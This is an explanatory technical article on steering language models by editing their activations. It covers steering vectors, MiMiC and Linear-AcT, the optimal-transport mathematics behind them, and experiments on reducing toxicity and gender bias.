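# Steering language models with learned linear maps on their activations: layer-by-layer and end-to-end training

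## How a language model is steered through its activations

Activation steering methods change how a language model behaves by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. They leave its weights, which are fixed in training, unchanged. They are often used to stop a model from writing toxic text. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, had DeepSeek-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, complete 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic language. A classifier flagged 4.3% of the completions as toxic, and 18.6% on a second, harsher set of prompts. The researchers then tried to lower those rates without retraining the model, using 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw, a public collection of labelled online comments.

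The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the weights further. This takes more computation as models grow, and Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) warn in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* that it can damage abilities unrelated to the target. Asking the model to avoid toxic text takes less computation, but it did little here. With the instruction "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" in front of every prompt, 4.2% of DeepSeek-7B's completions were still toxic, and the rate for Qwen-7B, another open model, rose from 3.9% to 6.8%.

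### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 entries. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, then updates these vectors in a series of layers, or blocks. Each block has two sublayers. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector they started from. If h is one token's vector as it enters a block, then in the notation of *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), slightly simplified, the block computes

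h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

new h = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

where Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before the sublayer uses it. After the last block the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It picks the next token from those scores and starts again on the longer text.

The running vector h is the residual stream. An activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that the model computes at one point inside the network for one token. The residual stream is made of activations, and so is the output of attention before the model adds it to h. Each sublayer only adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's first vector plus the sum of all earlier sublayer outputs. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) explains that this is why a researcher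 can read the stream at a chosen layer, replace it or add something to it, and run the rest of the model as usual.

After an edit, later layers apply the same functions to a changed input, so their output changes too, in ways that are hard to predict from the edit alone. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* about the simplest kind of edit, which adds the same fixed vector every time. The effect on the next token still depends on the activation the vector is added to and on everything the network does afterwards.

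### Where to insert a map

A steering map is a function that takes an activation vector and returns another of the same length, and it can be placed at almost any point in a block. The beginner's guide *Implementing activation steering* describes the residual stream as a frequent choice, and a map there acts on everything the model has accumulated so far. A map on the attention output acts on a single contribution before it is added to the stream. Papers often call this insertion point o_proj, short for output projection, after the matrix that performs the last step of attention in these models' code. The third common place is a normalisation layer. Gemma2-2B has an extra one after each sublayer, so its 26 blocks offer 52 such points. The label "post-attention layernorm" in a results table can refer to two somewhat different positions, because in Gemma2-2B it names the extra layer after attention,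 while in the Qwen and DeepSeek models it names the layer between the two sublayers that prepares the input of the MLP.

The choice of position strongly affects the results. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues had proposed a layer-by-layer method, Linear-AcT, and Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues fitted it to the 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences at two places in DeepSeek-7B. The maps cut toxic completions from 4.3% to 2.2% when applied to the attention output, but raised them to 5.6% when applied to the normalisation layers. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) compared edits inside attention with edits to the MLP output, on a task where a small Gemma model writes software tests. The attention edits could be made stronger before the output degraded badly, though the MLP edits did well at moderate strength. Neither comparison establishes a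 best position in general, and a result for one steering method at one position may not hold at another.

Once the positions are fixed, the steered model is a chain of frozen pieces and small maps. Suppose there are three insertion points. They cut the network into four stretches of computation, f₁ to f₄, and with a map T after each of the first three the output for a prompt x is

f₄(T₃(f₃(T₂(f₂(T₁(f₁(x)))))))

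The formula applies its functions from the inside out, so f₁ processes the prompt, T₁ edits the result, and f₂ processes the edited result. If every T returns its input unchanged, the formula is exactly the original model. A "layer" here is the computation between two insertion points, which may be less than a full block. When a map is applied to a sublayer's output, the residual stream bypasses the map unchanged, and the next f must include that bypass.

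### Affine maps and steering vectors

Nearly all the maps in this literature are affine or close to it. An affine map, T(z) = Az + b, multiplies a vector z by a matrix A and adds a constant vector b. Papers often call such maps linear. In Gemma2-2B, a full matrix at one insertion point would have about 5.3 million entries, far too many to determine from 64 sentences.

A coordinate-wise map drops most of that. It gives every coordinate its own scale and its own shift and never mixes coordinates:

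T(z) = ω ⊙ z + b

Here ω and b are vectors as long as z, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. If z = (3, −1), ω = (0.5, 1) and b = (0, 2), the result is (1.5, 1). Such a map needs 4,608 numbers per insertion point in Gemma2-2B. All 52 normalisation points together need about 240,000, which Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues calculate take up less than a megabyte. However, with a coordinate-wise map, the change to one coordinate cannot depend on the value of another.

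A steering vector is an even simpler case, where every scale is 1 and the method only adds a constant vector b to the activations. For example, *Implementing activation steering* computes a vector by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Adding this vector makes the model continue "I think dogs are" with "the absolute best", and subtracting it gives "icky, I hate them". Most methods also have a strength setting, λ, which blends the old activation with the new one as (1 − λ)z + λT(z). Setting λ = 0 leaves the activation unchanged, and λ = 1 applies the full map. For a steering vector, the blend reduces to z + λb.

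### Two sets of sentences and no pairs

The 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences come from different comments about different things, so the data has no non-toxic version of each toxic sentence. Ordinary regression can't be used because it needs a correct answer for each example, and the activation vector that each toxic sentence should have had is unknown.

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues run every sentence in both sets through the model and average the activations over each sentence's tokens, which gives one vector per sentence. Each coordinate then has 32 source values, from the toxic sentences, and 32 target values, from the non-toxic ones. A steering map can aim to make the distribution of the source values match that of the target values. Any individual sentence may land anywhere within the target distribution.

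The data are easy to collect because training the map takes only two sets of text. But the map picks up every difference between the sets. If the toxic comments are shorter, or more often about sport, a map that matches the two distributions will reproduce some of those differences too. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend entirely on the samples, and 32 values give only a rough estimate of a distribution.

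### Measuring the gap by sorting

Matching two sets of numbers requires a measure of how far apart they are. Linear-AcT and LinEAS (the method of Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues) build on the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (Peyré, 2025) defines this distance, in any number of dimensions, as the smallest average squared distance over all ways of matching the mass of one distribution to the mass of the other. For two sets of n numbers, it is the smallest average squared gap that can be achieved by pairing the source values one-to-one with the target values.

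In one dimension, the best pairing can be found without a search, by sorting both sets and matching smallest with smallest, second with second, and so on. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives this as an algorithm for any convex cost. With squared distance, for example, if two source values satisfy a₁ < a₂ and two target values satisfy b₁ < b₂, pairing them in order gives a smaller total than pairing them crosswise. The difference is exactly 2(a₂ − a₁)(b₂ − b₁), which is always positive. Uncrossing any crossed pair therefore lowers the total, until only the sorted pairing is left. *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (2019) reports that sorting takes on the order of n log n steps, against n³ log n for a general transport problem. This speed matters because a steering method may have to repeat the comparison for thousands of coordinates.

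Suppose the source values at one coordinate are 0, 1 and 2 and the target values are 1, 3 and 5. Pairing them in sorted order gives gaps of 1, 2 and 3, so the squared distance is (1 + 4 + 9)/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67. Pairing them in reverse order would give 10. The best shift adds 2, which makes the two averages equal. The source values become 2, 3 and 4, and the squared distance drops to 2/3. The affine map 2a + 1 turns the source values into 1, 3 and 5, so the distance is zero. A shift cannot do this because the target values are more spread out than the source values.

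Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues compute this distance separately at each coordinate of a layer and add up the results to get their distributional loss for that layer. The loss does not measure how coordinates vary together. For example, suppose two sentences have activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), and two others have (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both sets have the values 0 and 1 at each coordinate, so the loss between them is zero, although they have no vector in common.

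### Toxicity and utility

The distributional loss does not directly measure the generated text, so the experiments also score the output. The first set of prompts above came from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), a collection of text openings, and the second, of 2,546 prompts, was Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET). For both, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues report the percentage of completions that a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa flags as toxic. The RTP rates are low even before steering. DeepSeek-7B's rate is 4.3%, or 43 completions in a thousand, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points between runs, so small differences between methods on RTP deserve little weight. TET leaves more room for a reduction, with about 470 toxic completions before steering.

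The other two measures track utility, the general abilities that steering should leave intact. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, here a fixed set of 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, so lower is better. A perplexity of 8.5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8.5 equally likely tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

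Without these two checks, the best detoxification method in the study would appear to be one that ruins the model. Adding a mean-difference steering vector at every layer of DeepSeek-7B cut toxicity to 0.07% on RTP and 0.33% on TET, but it also raised perplexity from 8.5 to over 1,000 and lowered MMLU from 48% to 23%. A model this damaged can still get a low toxicity score because the classifier doesn't flag random words as toxic. Adding the same kind of vector only at the middle layer kept perplexity at 8.7, but toxicity on RTP was 4.7%, no better than without steering.

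*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) offers some theory for this kind of failure. It proves that, in a much simplified transformer, as the strength of a mean-difference vector grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, until a few tokens have nearly all the probability. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at lower strengths than related ones, so there is a range of strengths in which steering works before the output degenerates. The strengths at which tokens peak depend on the prompt. Experiments on eleven language models supported the predictions.

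Perplexity and MMLU are still a fairly limited check for side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on two instruction-tuned Gemma models with 15 measures, including fluency, relevance to the instruction, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. No activation method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage overall. Prompting did better here than on DeepSeek-7B, where it failed, but the tasks differ. Yang and colleagues mostly asked models to express a given concept, and had another language model write the prompts. Their 23 methods don't include Linear-AcT or LinEAS, but methods with trained interventions tended to balance the intended effect against side effects better than methods that compute a direction without optimisation.

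### Three ways to fit the maps

With several insertion points, each map depends on the earlier ones, because T₁ changes the input to f₂ and therefore the activations that T₂ has to correct. Independent training does not account for this dependence and fits each layer's map on activations from the unmodified model. Sequential training fits the maps in order from the first layer to the last, with the earlier maps applied. Joint training, also called end-to-end training, adjusts all the maps at once by gradient descent on the summed loss of all layers.

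## Matching means and covariances at one layer: steering vectors and MiMiC

The earliest of these methods compute a map without gradient descent. A researcher runs two sets of texts through the unmodified model, records the activations at a chosen point, and computes the map from their averages. Three methods from 2023, ActAdd, CAA and ITI, compute steering vectors roughly this way. MiMiC, from 2024, also uses the covariance of the activations, which describes how widely each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

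### Three ways to compute a steering vector

Activation addition, or ActAdd, needs only one pair of prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, take two prompts that differ in the intended property, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens. They run each prompt through the model and record the residual stream as it enters a chosen layer. Subtracting the second record from the first gives one vector for each token position. During generation they multiply these vectors by a coefficient c and add them to the stream at the same layer, usually at the start of the user's prompt:

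h ← h + c(h₊ − h₋)

The user has to find a good layer and a good c by trial and error. An earlier version of the paper, *Activation Addition*, gives 3 to 15 as the typical range for c and reports that adding h₊ alone works less well than adding the difference. At the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, adding the vector for "weddings" minus a blank prompt raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. Detoxification was harder, with Llama-3-8B's toxicity score falling only from 0.114 to 0.108 on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

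A vector from a single pair also picks up whatever else separates those two prompts. Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, build each pair from one multiple-choice question with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour in question. The two prompts are identical up to the answer letter, where one has "A" and the other "B". If a₊ and a₋ are the activations at that letter, the vector for n questions is

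v = (1/n) Σ (a₊ − a₋)

and the method adds a multiple of v at every token position after the user's prompt. The average of the differences equals the difference of the two averages, so the same formula works for unpaired sets such as the 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The advantage of pairs is that the rest of the text is the same on both sides and cancels.

Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA on the chat versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model family, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. They computed vectors for seven behaviours from 290 to 1,000 questions each, then measured the average probability the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour on 50 new questions. At layer 13 of the 13-billion-weight model, the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and changes) raised this score from 0.57 to 0.83 with a multiplier of +1 and lowered it to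 0.45 with −1. The sycophancy vector, although computed from 1,000 questions, lowered its score with both multipliers, from 0.63 to 0.60 with +1 and to 0.56 with −1.

Panickssery and colleagues also tested for side effects on a two-option version of MMLU, where guessing scores 0.50. The unsteered model scored 0.63, and the steered ones scored between 0.57 and 0.65. They do not consider this a significant effect, but a drop to 0.57 removes almost half of the model's margin over guessing. Larger multipliers made free-form answers worse. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that CAA ignores how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context, so the same multiplier can have uneven effects.

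Inference-time intervention, or ITI, works inside attention. An attention sublayer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and each contribute to its output. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, took 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For every head they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the head's activation at the last token whether the answer is true. The best probe was right on 83.3% of held-out pairs, while many others did no better than chance. Li and colleagues selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the activation x of each one at every generation step:

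x ← x + ασθ

Here θ is a direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the strength. For θ they tried both the direction the probe learned and the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.

On LLaMA-7B, the difference of means did clearly better than the probe directions. A model can be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment", so Li and colleagues multiplied the truthfulness score by a score for informativeness. With the best α for each type of direction, the product rose from 30.5% without steering to 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with probe directions and 42.3% with mean differences.

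ITI edits heads in several layers, but Li and colleagues computed every direction on the unmodified model, so this is independent training in the terms used above. Shifting all heads instead of only the selected ones lowered the score to 35.4%, even with a separately tuned strength. The lower score does not show that shifts in different layers interfered with one another, because many of the extra heads carried almost no information about truth. Since the shifts are constant, the intervention is equivalent to adding one steering vector per layer to the attention output, and a user can permanently add it to the model's bias terms.

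### What happens as the strength grows

All three methods require choosing the strength by trial and error. In ITI, the score rose with the multiplier α up to a point and then fell. The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues describes how steering makes the probabilities of single tokens rise and fall, how it changes the probability of the target concept as a whole, and how it damages the model's general performance. Their simplified model treats a concept as a set of tokens, allows only one concept in each context, and assumes that training has reproduced the next-token frequencies in the data exactly. Under these assumptions, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as α grows and never falls.

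The damage, by contrast, grows with the square of the multiplier α when α is small. Steering raises cross-entropy, the model's average prediction error (perplexity is its exponential), in proportion to α², so halving α cuts the damage to about a quarter. This is because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest error it can reach on its data, so a small step in any direction has no first-order effect, and the second-order effect can only raise the error.

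At very large α, the model's output no longer depends on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for standard transformers, as well as their simplified model, when the vector v is added at every token position. Later sublayers only add to the residual stream, so the term αv remains in it to the end. Each of those sublayers normalises its input first, so the sum of their changes, R, stays bounded as α grows. The model computes its final scores from Norm(h + αv + R), which therefore approaches Norm(v), and v is the same for every prompt. Cross-entropy then levels off because the output stops changing.

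Measurements on a million tokens of web text matched the quadratic start and the plateau. The S-shaped curve was less regular. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. For some layers and concepts, punctuation became the most likely next token at intermediate strengths and the output degenerated. For the concept "evil" in a small Gemma model, the curve rose too early because the judge counted weakly related words such as "cold" and "sad". A stricter instruction removed most of this spurious rise. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output begins to degenerate, then searching below it for the strength that has the largest effect while keeping cross-entropy within a set limit.

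### Affine guardedness and the mean shift

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why the difference of means is a good vector to add. It derives this reason from concept erasure, the removal of a piece of information, such as gender, from a model's activations.

A linear predictor computes a score w·h + b from an activation h, and can be trained to distinguish toxic activations from non-toxic ones. A map affinely guards the activations against the concept of toxicity if no linear predictor on the mapped activations has a lower average loss than the best predictor that gives every activation the same score. The loss here is convex, such as squared error or logistic loss.

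Guardedness holds exactly when the two sets have the same mean after the map. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced an erasure method of the same name, gives a short proof that equal means are sufficient. With a convex loss, replacing every score in a class with the class average cannot raise the average loss, by Jensen's inequality. For a linear predictor, the average score of a class is the score of the class mean. If the two means are equal, both classes get the same average score, and the predictor does no better than a constant. Conversely, if the means differ, a score along the line between them is higher on average for one class, which a linear predictor can use.

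Erasure may change both the source and the target activations, and afterwards the model may be unable to tell toxic from non-toxic text. Singh and colleagues point out that such a model could write toxic text more often. They define a steering map as one that changes only the source activations, so the guardedness condition requires the steered source activations to have the same mean as the target activations.

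Many maps meet this condition, including one that sends every source activation to the target mean and destroys everything else in it. Singh and colleagues therefore look for the affine map with the smallest average squared change. Let m be the source mean and m′ the target mean, and let d(h) = T(h) − h be the displacement of one source activation. The condition fixes the average displacement at m′ − m. The average squared length of any random vector is the squared length of its average plus its total variance, so

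E‖d(h)‖² = ‖m′ − m‖² + variance of d(h)

where E stands for the average over the source set. The first term is fixed. The variance is zero when every activation moves by the same amount, so the best map is T(h) = h + (m′ − m), which adds the mean-difference steering vector. Singh and colleagues prove this for affine maps with Lagrange multipliers. Nothing in the shorter argument requires T to be affine, so no nonlinear map can match the means with a smaller change either.

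The least-squares argument supports only λ = 1, the strength at which the means coincide, but practitioners often use other strengths. In the comparison of directions, ITI worked best with shifts of 15 standard deviations along the probe directions (α = 15) and 20 along the mean differences (α = 20). True and false answers overlapped heavily in the head that Li and colleagues plotted, so shifts of this size go far beyond the target mean.

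A mean shift also preserves the distances between source activations, the variance of each coordinate and all the correlations. In the earlier example, the shifted source values 2, 3 and 4 have the same mean as the target values 1, 3 and 5, but a nonlinear rule can still recognise 1 and 5 as target values because they lie further from that mean. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that small neural networks may still recover a concept after erasure has made the means equal. Even a linear score can remain informative when judged by how well it ranks pairs of examples rather than by its average loss.

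### MiMiC: matching the covariance as well

Singh and colleagues' second map, MiMiC (Minimally Modified Counterfactuals), gives the steered source activations both the mean and the covariance of the target. Let S and S′ be the covariance matrices of the source and the target. Each has the variances of the coordinates on its diagonal and the covariances between pairs of coordinates everywhere else. An affine map that matches the means has the form

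T(h) = m′ + A(h − m)

and it changes the covariance from S to ASAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The second condition is therefore ASAᵀ = S′.

This equation has many solutions. If S and S′ are both the identity matrix, for instance, every rotation satisfies it. An appendix to *Representation Surgery* states that the conditions alone determine A, which is a mistake, though the final formula is correct. The least-squares criterion is what selects a single solution. The average squared change is

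E‖T(h) − h‖² = ‖m′ − m‖² + tr(S) + tr(S′) − 2 tr(AS)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on A, so the best A is the one with the largest tr(AS).

To find it, let S^(1/2) be the square root of S, the symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues that gives S when multiplied by itself. Define M = S^(1/2) A S^(1/2). Then tr(M) = tr(AS), and the covariance condition becomes

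M Mᵀ = S^(1/2) S′ S^(1/2)

This fixes the singular values of M, the factors by which M stretches space along its main axes. The trace of a matrix is never larger than the sum of its singular values, and the two are equal only if the matrix is symmetric without negative eigenvalues. The best M is therefore the square root of the right-hand side, and solving for A gives

A = S^(−1/2) (S^(1/2) S′ S^(1/2))^(1/2) S^(−1/2)

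The formula uses S^(−1/2), which exists only if S has full rank, meaning that the source activations vary in every direction.

With a single coordinate, A is the target standard deviation divided by the source standard deviation. In the earlier example with three values on each side, this ratio is 2, and MiMiC is the map 2a + 1, which brought the distance to zero. If the covariances are equal, A is the identity matrix and MiMiC reduces to the mean shift.

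When both sets of activations are Gaussian, MiMiC is the optimal transport map from one to the other. Singh and colleagues take this result from Knott and Smith (1984). Mean and covariance determine a Gaussian completely, so matching them matches the whole distribution. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) notes that adding the mean difference is therefore an optimal transport map between Gaussians with equal covariances. For other distributions, MiMiC still matches the mean and covariance but may miss other differences, such as separate clusters, which the later method CHaRS models explicitly.

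Real activations can be far from this ideal. *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* (2026) fitted the same Gaussian map to the change in activations from one layer to the next. At the exit of Pythia-160m, a small open model, the map accounted for 39% of that change. The experiment did not compare toxic with non-toxic text, where the proportion may be different. *SAKE* (2025) uses the formula to edit facts rather than steer behaviour, applying it to the last hidden state of a prompt's final token.

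### A worked example with correlated coordinates

Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in both the source and the target. The coordinates are uncorrelated in the source and have a correlation of 0.6 in the target. The source covariance S is the identity matrix, and the target covariance S′ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere.

With S equal to the identity, the formula reduces to A = (S′)^(1/2). The matrix S′ multiplies vectors along (1, 1) by 1.6 and vectors along (1, −1) by 0.4. Its square root multiplies them by √1.6 = 1.265 and √0.4 = 0.632. Half the sum of these two factors gives the diagonal entries of A, 0.949, and half their difference gives the off-diagonal entries, 0.316:

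T(x, y) = (0.949x + 0.316y, 0.316x + 0.949y)

The new coordinates each have variance 0.949² + 0.316² = 1, as before, and their correlation is 2 × 0.949 × 0.316 = 0.6. A moves the point (1, 1) out to (1.265, 1.265) and the point (1, −1) in to (0.632, −0.632). Another matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), also produces the target covariance, but its average squared change is 0.40, compared with 0.21 for A.

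A mean shift does nothing here because the means already agree. Scaling and shifting each coordinate separately to match its mean and variance also does nothing, because the variances agree too. Only a map that mixes the coordinates can introduce the correlation.

### Bias and toxicity experiments

MiMiC applies only to source activations, but at run time the model's activations come without labels, so Singh and colleagues had to guess which ones to steer. In the gender-bias experiment, they trained a small neural network that predicted the label with 96.8% accuracy. For text generation, they steered an activation only if it was closer to the source mean than to the target mean.

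The gender-bias experiment used Bios, a collection of short web biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. Singh and colleagues turned each biography into a single vector from the last layer of BERT-base, GPT-2 or Llama 2 7B. They mapped the vectors of men towards those of women, then trained a logistic regression to predict profession from the resulting vectors. To measure bias, they calculated the difference between the proportions of men and women in each profession that the classifier identified correctly, then took the root mean square of these differences over all professions.

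| Model | Gap, unedited | Gap, mean shift | Gap, MiMiC | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy, MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 79.9% | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 67.6% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 | 78.6% | 78.3% |

MiMiC produced the smallest gap for every model and reduced accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. The mean shift reduced the gap little on BERT-base and Llama 2. Equal means over all biographies do not imply equal means within each profession, so a linear classifier of professions can still treat men and women differently. MiMiC also stopped biographies from clustering by gender. About 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, the proportion expected by chance.

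Matching the covariance brought no such advantage in an experiment on dialect. Singh and colleagues classified the sentiment of tweets in African-American and Standard American English, and varied how strongly sentiment was correlated with dialect. In the most skewed version, 95% of the African-American English tweets were positive. The gap between dialects fell from 0.193 to 0.086 with MiMiC and to 0.069 with the mean shift, and accuracy dropped from 90.7% to 64.7% with either. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because dialect helped predict sentiment in that version. The mean shift left the smaller gap at seven of the ten levels of skew.

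For the toxicity experiment, they fitted both maps to labelled Jigsaw comments and applied them to the last hidden state of GPT-2 large at each generation step. They sampled 25 completions of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the completions with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. The first results column below is the score of each prompt's most toxic completion, averaged over prompts. The last column is perplexity on WikiText-2, which is ordinary encyclopedia text.

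| Map | Maximum toxicity | Proportion toxic | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.25 | 22.6 |
| Mean shift, selected activations | 0.33 | 0.16 | 22.7 |
| MiMiC, selected activations | 0.29 | 0.09 | 24.2 |
| Mean shift, all activations | 0.28 | 0.11 | 23.7 |
| MiMiC, all activations | 0.17 | 0.03 | 54.0 |

With selective steering, MiMiC reduced toxicity more than the mean shift did. But the mean shift applied to all activations did about as well as selective MiMiC, with slightly lower perplexity on WikiText-2 and slightly less fluent completions, so it is hard to tell how much of MiMiC's advantage comes from matching the covariance and how much from stronger steering. DExperts, an earlier method that relies on additional fine-tuned models, did better than selective MiMiC, with a maximum toxicity of 0.21 and more fluent text. The edit came after the last layer, so the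 experiment doesn't show how MiMiC maps at several layers would affect one another.

Applying MiMiC to all activations gave the lowest toxicity in the study but more than doubled perplexity. The worked example suggests why perplexity rose. If A acts on activations that already have the target covariance S′, their new covariance is AS′A, which in the example equals S′ multiplied by itself. The variances rise from 1 to 1.36 and the correlation from 0.6 to 0.88. A mean shift also moves such activations too far, but it does not change their covariance.

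### The cost of a full covariance

MiMiC's full matrices require a lot of memory and computation. At all 52 normalisation points of Gemma2-2B, they would hold 276 million numbers, about a tenth as many as the model has weights and over a thousand times as many as coordinate-wise maps need. The model would also have to apply each matrix to every token's vector.

The shortage of data is a more serious problem. After the sample mean is subtracted from 32 activation vectors, the deviations add up to zero, so any 31 of them determine the other. A covariance matrix estimated from them therefore has rank at most 31. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in at least 2,273 independent directions, so S^(−1/2) does not exist.

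The usual repairs work badly here. A pseudo-inverse, which inverts S only in the directions where the sample varies, gives an A of rank at most 31, and T then discards everything in the activation outside those directions. Adding a small constant ε to the variance in every direction makes S invertible, but A can then greatly stretch directions in which the source sample has no variance. If the target sample has variance 1 in such a direction, and the direction does not interact with the others, A stretches it by √((1 + ε)/ε), which is about 10 for ε = 0.01. The source sample may lack variance there only because of which 32 sentences the researcher chose. If a new prompt's activation does differ from the source mean in that direction, A magnifies the difference tenfold. Singh and colleagues worked with much larger labelled datasets, and for Llama 2 they first reduced the vectors to 768 dimensions.

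Means and the variances of individual coordinates need far less data. With 32 independent samples on each side and similar spreads, the estimated difference of means at one coordinate has a standard error of about √(2/32) = 1/4 of that coordinate's standard deviation. For roughly Gaussian values, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 13%. These rough estimates are enough to fit a separate scale and shift for each coordinate, provided the map leaves the correlations between coordinates unchanged.

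## Linear-AcT: one closed-form scale and shift for every coordinate

Linear-AcT (linear activation transport) transforms each coordinate separately. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues compute the scale and shift for every coordinate at every insertion point from a formula, without gradient descent. They also test Mean-AcT, which fixes every scale at 1 and is therefore a mean-difference steering vector. Comparing the two shows how much the scale contributes.

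### Least squares on sorted values

Take one coordinate, with n source values and n target values. Sort both lists in increasing order, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the i-th smallest value on each side. This is the pairing behind the 1D Wasserstein distance, and it turns unpaired data into an ordinary regression problem. Linear-AcT uses the scale ω and the shift β that minimise

Σ (bᵢ − ωaᵢ − β)²

For any given ω, the sum is smallest when the remaining gaps average zero, so

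β = mean(b) − ω · mean(a)

Now subtract its own mean from each list and call the results ãᵢ and b̃ᵢ. The sum becomes Σ(b̃ᵢ − ωãᵢ)², whose derivative with respect to ω is zero at

ω = Σ ãᵢb̃ᵢ / Σ ãᵢ²

In the earlier example, the source values are 0, 1 and 2 and the target values are 1, 3 and 5. Subtracting each list's mean gives −1, 0, 1 and −2, 0, 2. The products of the paired entries add up to 4 and the squares of the first list add up to 2, so ω = 4/2 = 2 and β = 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. The map 2a + 1 takes each source value exactly to its target, while the mean shift leaves an average squared distance of 2/3.

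The conference version has the correct formula. The first preprint by Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues and a later preprint version both mistakenly have the sum of b̃ᵢ² in the denominator. In the example, this error would give ω = 1/2 and β = 2.5 and leave a squared distance of 1.5, more than twice what the mean shift leaves.

Both lists are in ascending order, so the sum of products is never negative, and neither is ω. The map therefore keeps the source values in order, and the sorted pairing is still optimal after the map is applied. This means the minimised sum, divided by n, is the squared Wasserstein distance that remains between the mapped source values and the target values. No other affine map with a non-negative scale gives a smaller distance.

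For a single coordinate, MiMiC's scale is the target standard deviation σ_b divided by the source standard deviation σ_a. Linear-AcT's scale is that ratio times r, the correlation between the two sorted lists. The correlation is 1 only if one list is a scaled and shifted copy of the other. Suppose the target values were 0, 0 and 3 instead. Then r is 0.87, Linear-AcT's scale is 1.5 and MiMiC's is 1.73. MiMiC reproduces the target variance exactly, but its mean squared distance to the target values is 0.54, compared with 0.50 for Linear-AcT.

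By the same algebra, adding the scale at one coordinate lowers the squared distance by σ_a²(ω − 1)² compared with the mean shift alone, so a steering vector does nearly as well where the fitted scale is close to 1. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues plotted the standard deviations of toxic and non-toxic activations in Gemma2-2B and found that they differ.

An affine map only approximates the exact optimal transport map, which in one dimension sends each source value to the target value of the same rank and can be nonlinear. Storing a separate curve for each coordinate would take far more memory. The activation distributions that the researchers examined mostly had a single peak, which makes a straight line a reasonable choice, and they leave distributions with several peaks to future work. For five layers of Gemma2-2B, they plotted the coordinates with the largest remaining mismatch relative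 to their size, and even there the steered toxic values overlapped well with the non-toxic ones.

### Token averages and the observed range

Each sentence contributes one number to the sorted lists, the average activation over its tokens. Averaging limits storage, since the number of saved activations would otherwise grow with the length of the texts. But during generation, the map acts on each token's activation separately.

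Any fitted line is unreliable far from the source values. These experiments usually use hundreds of sentences, so few source values lie in the tails and the estimate is poor there. To remove a behaviour, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues therefore apply the map only to activations between the smallest and largest source values, and leave all others unchanged. They set no limit when inducing a concept. The limit matters most where the target values are more spread out than the source values, because the scale then exceeds 1 and pushes extreme values further out.

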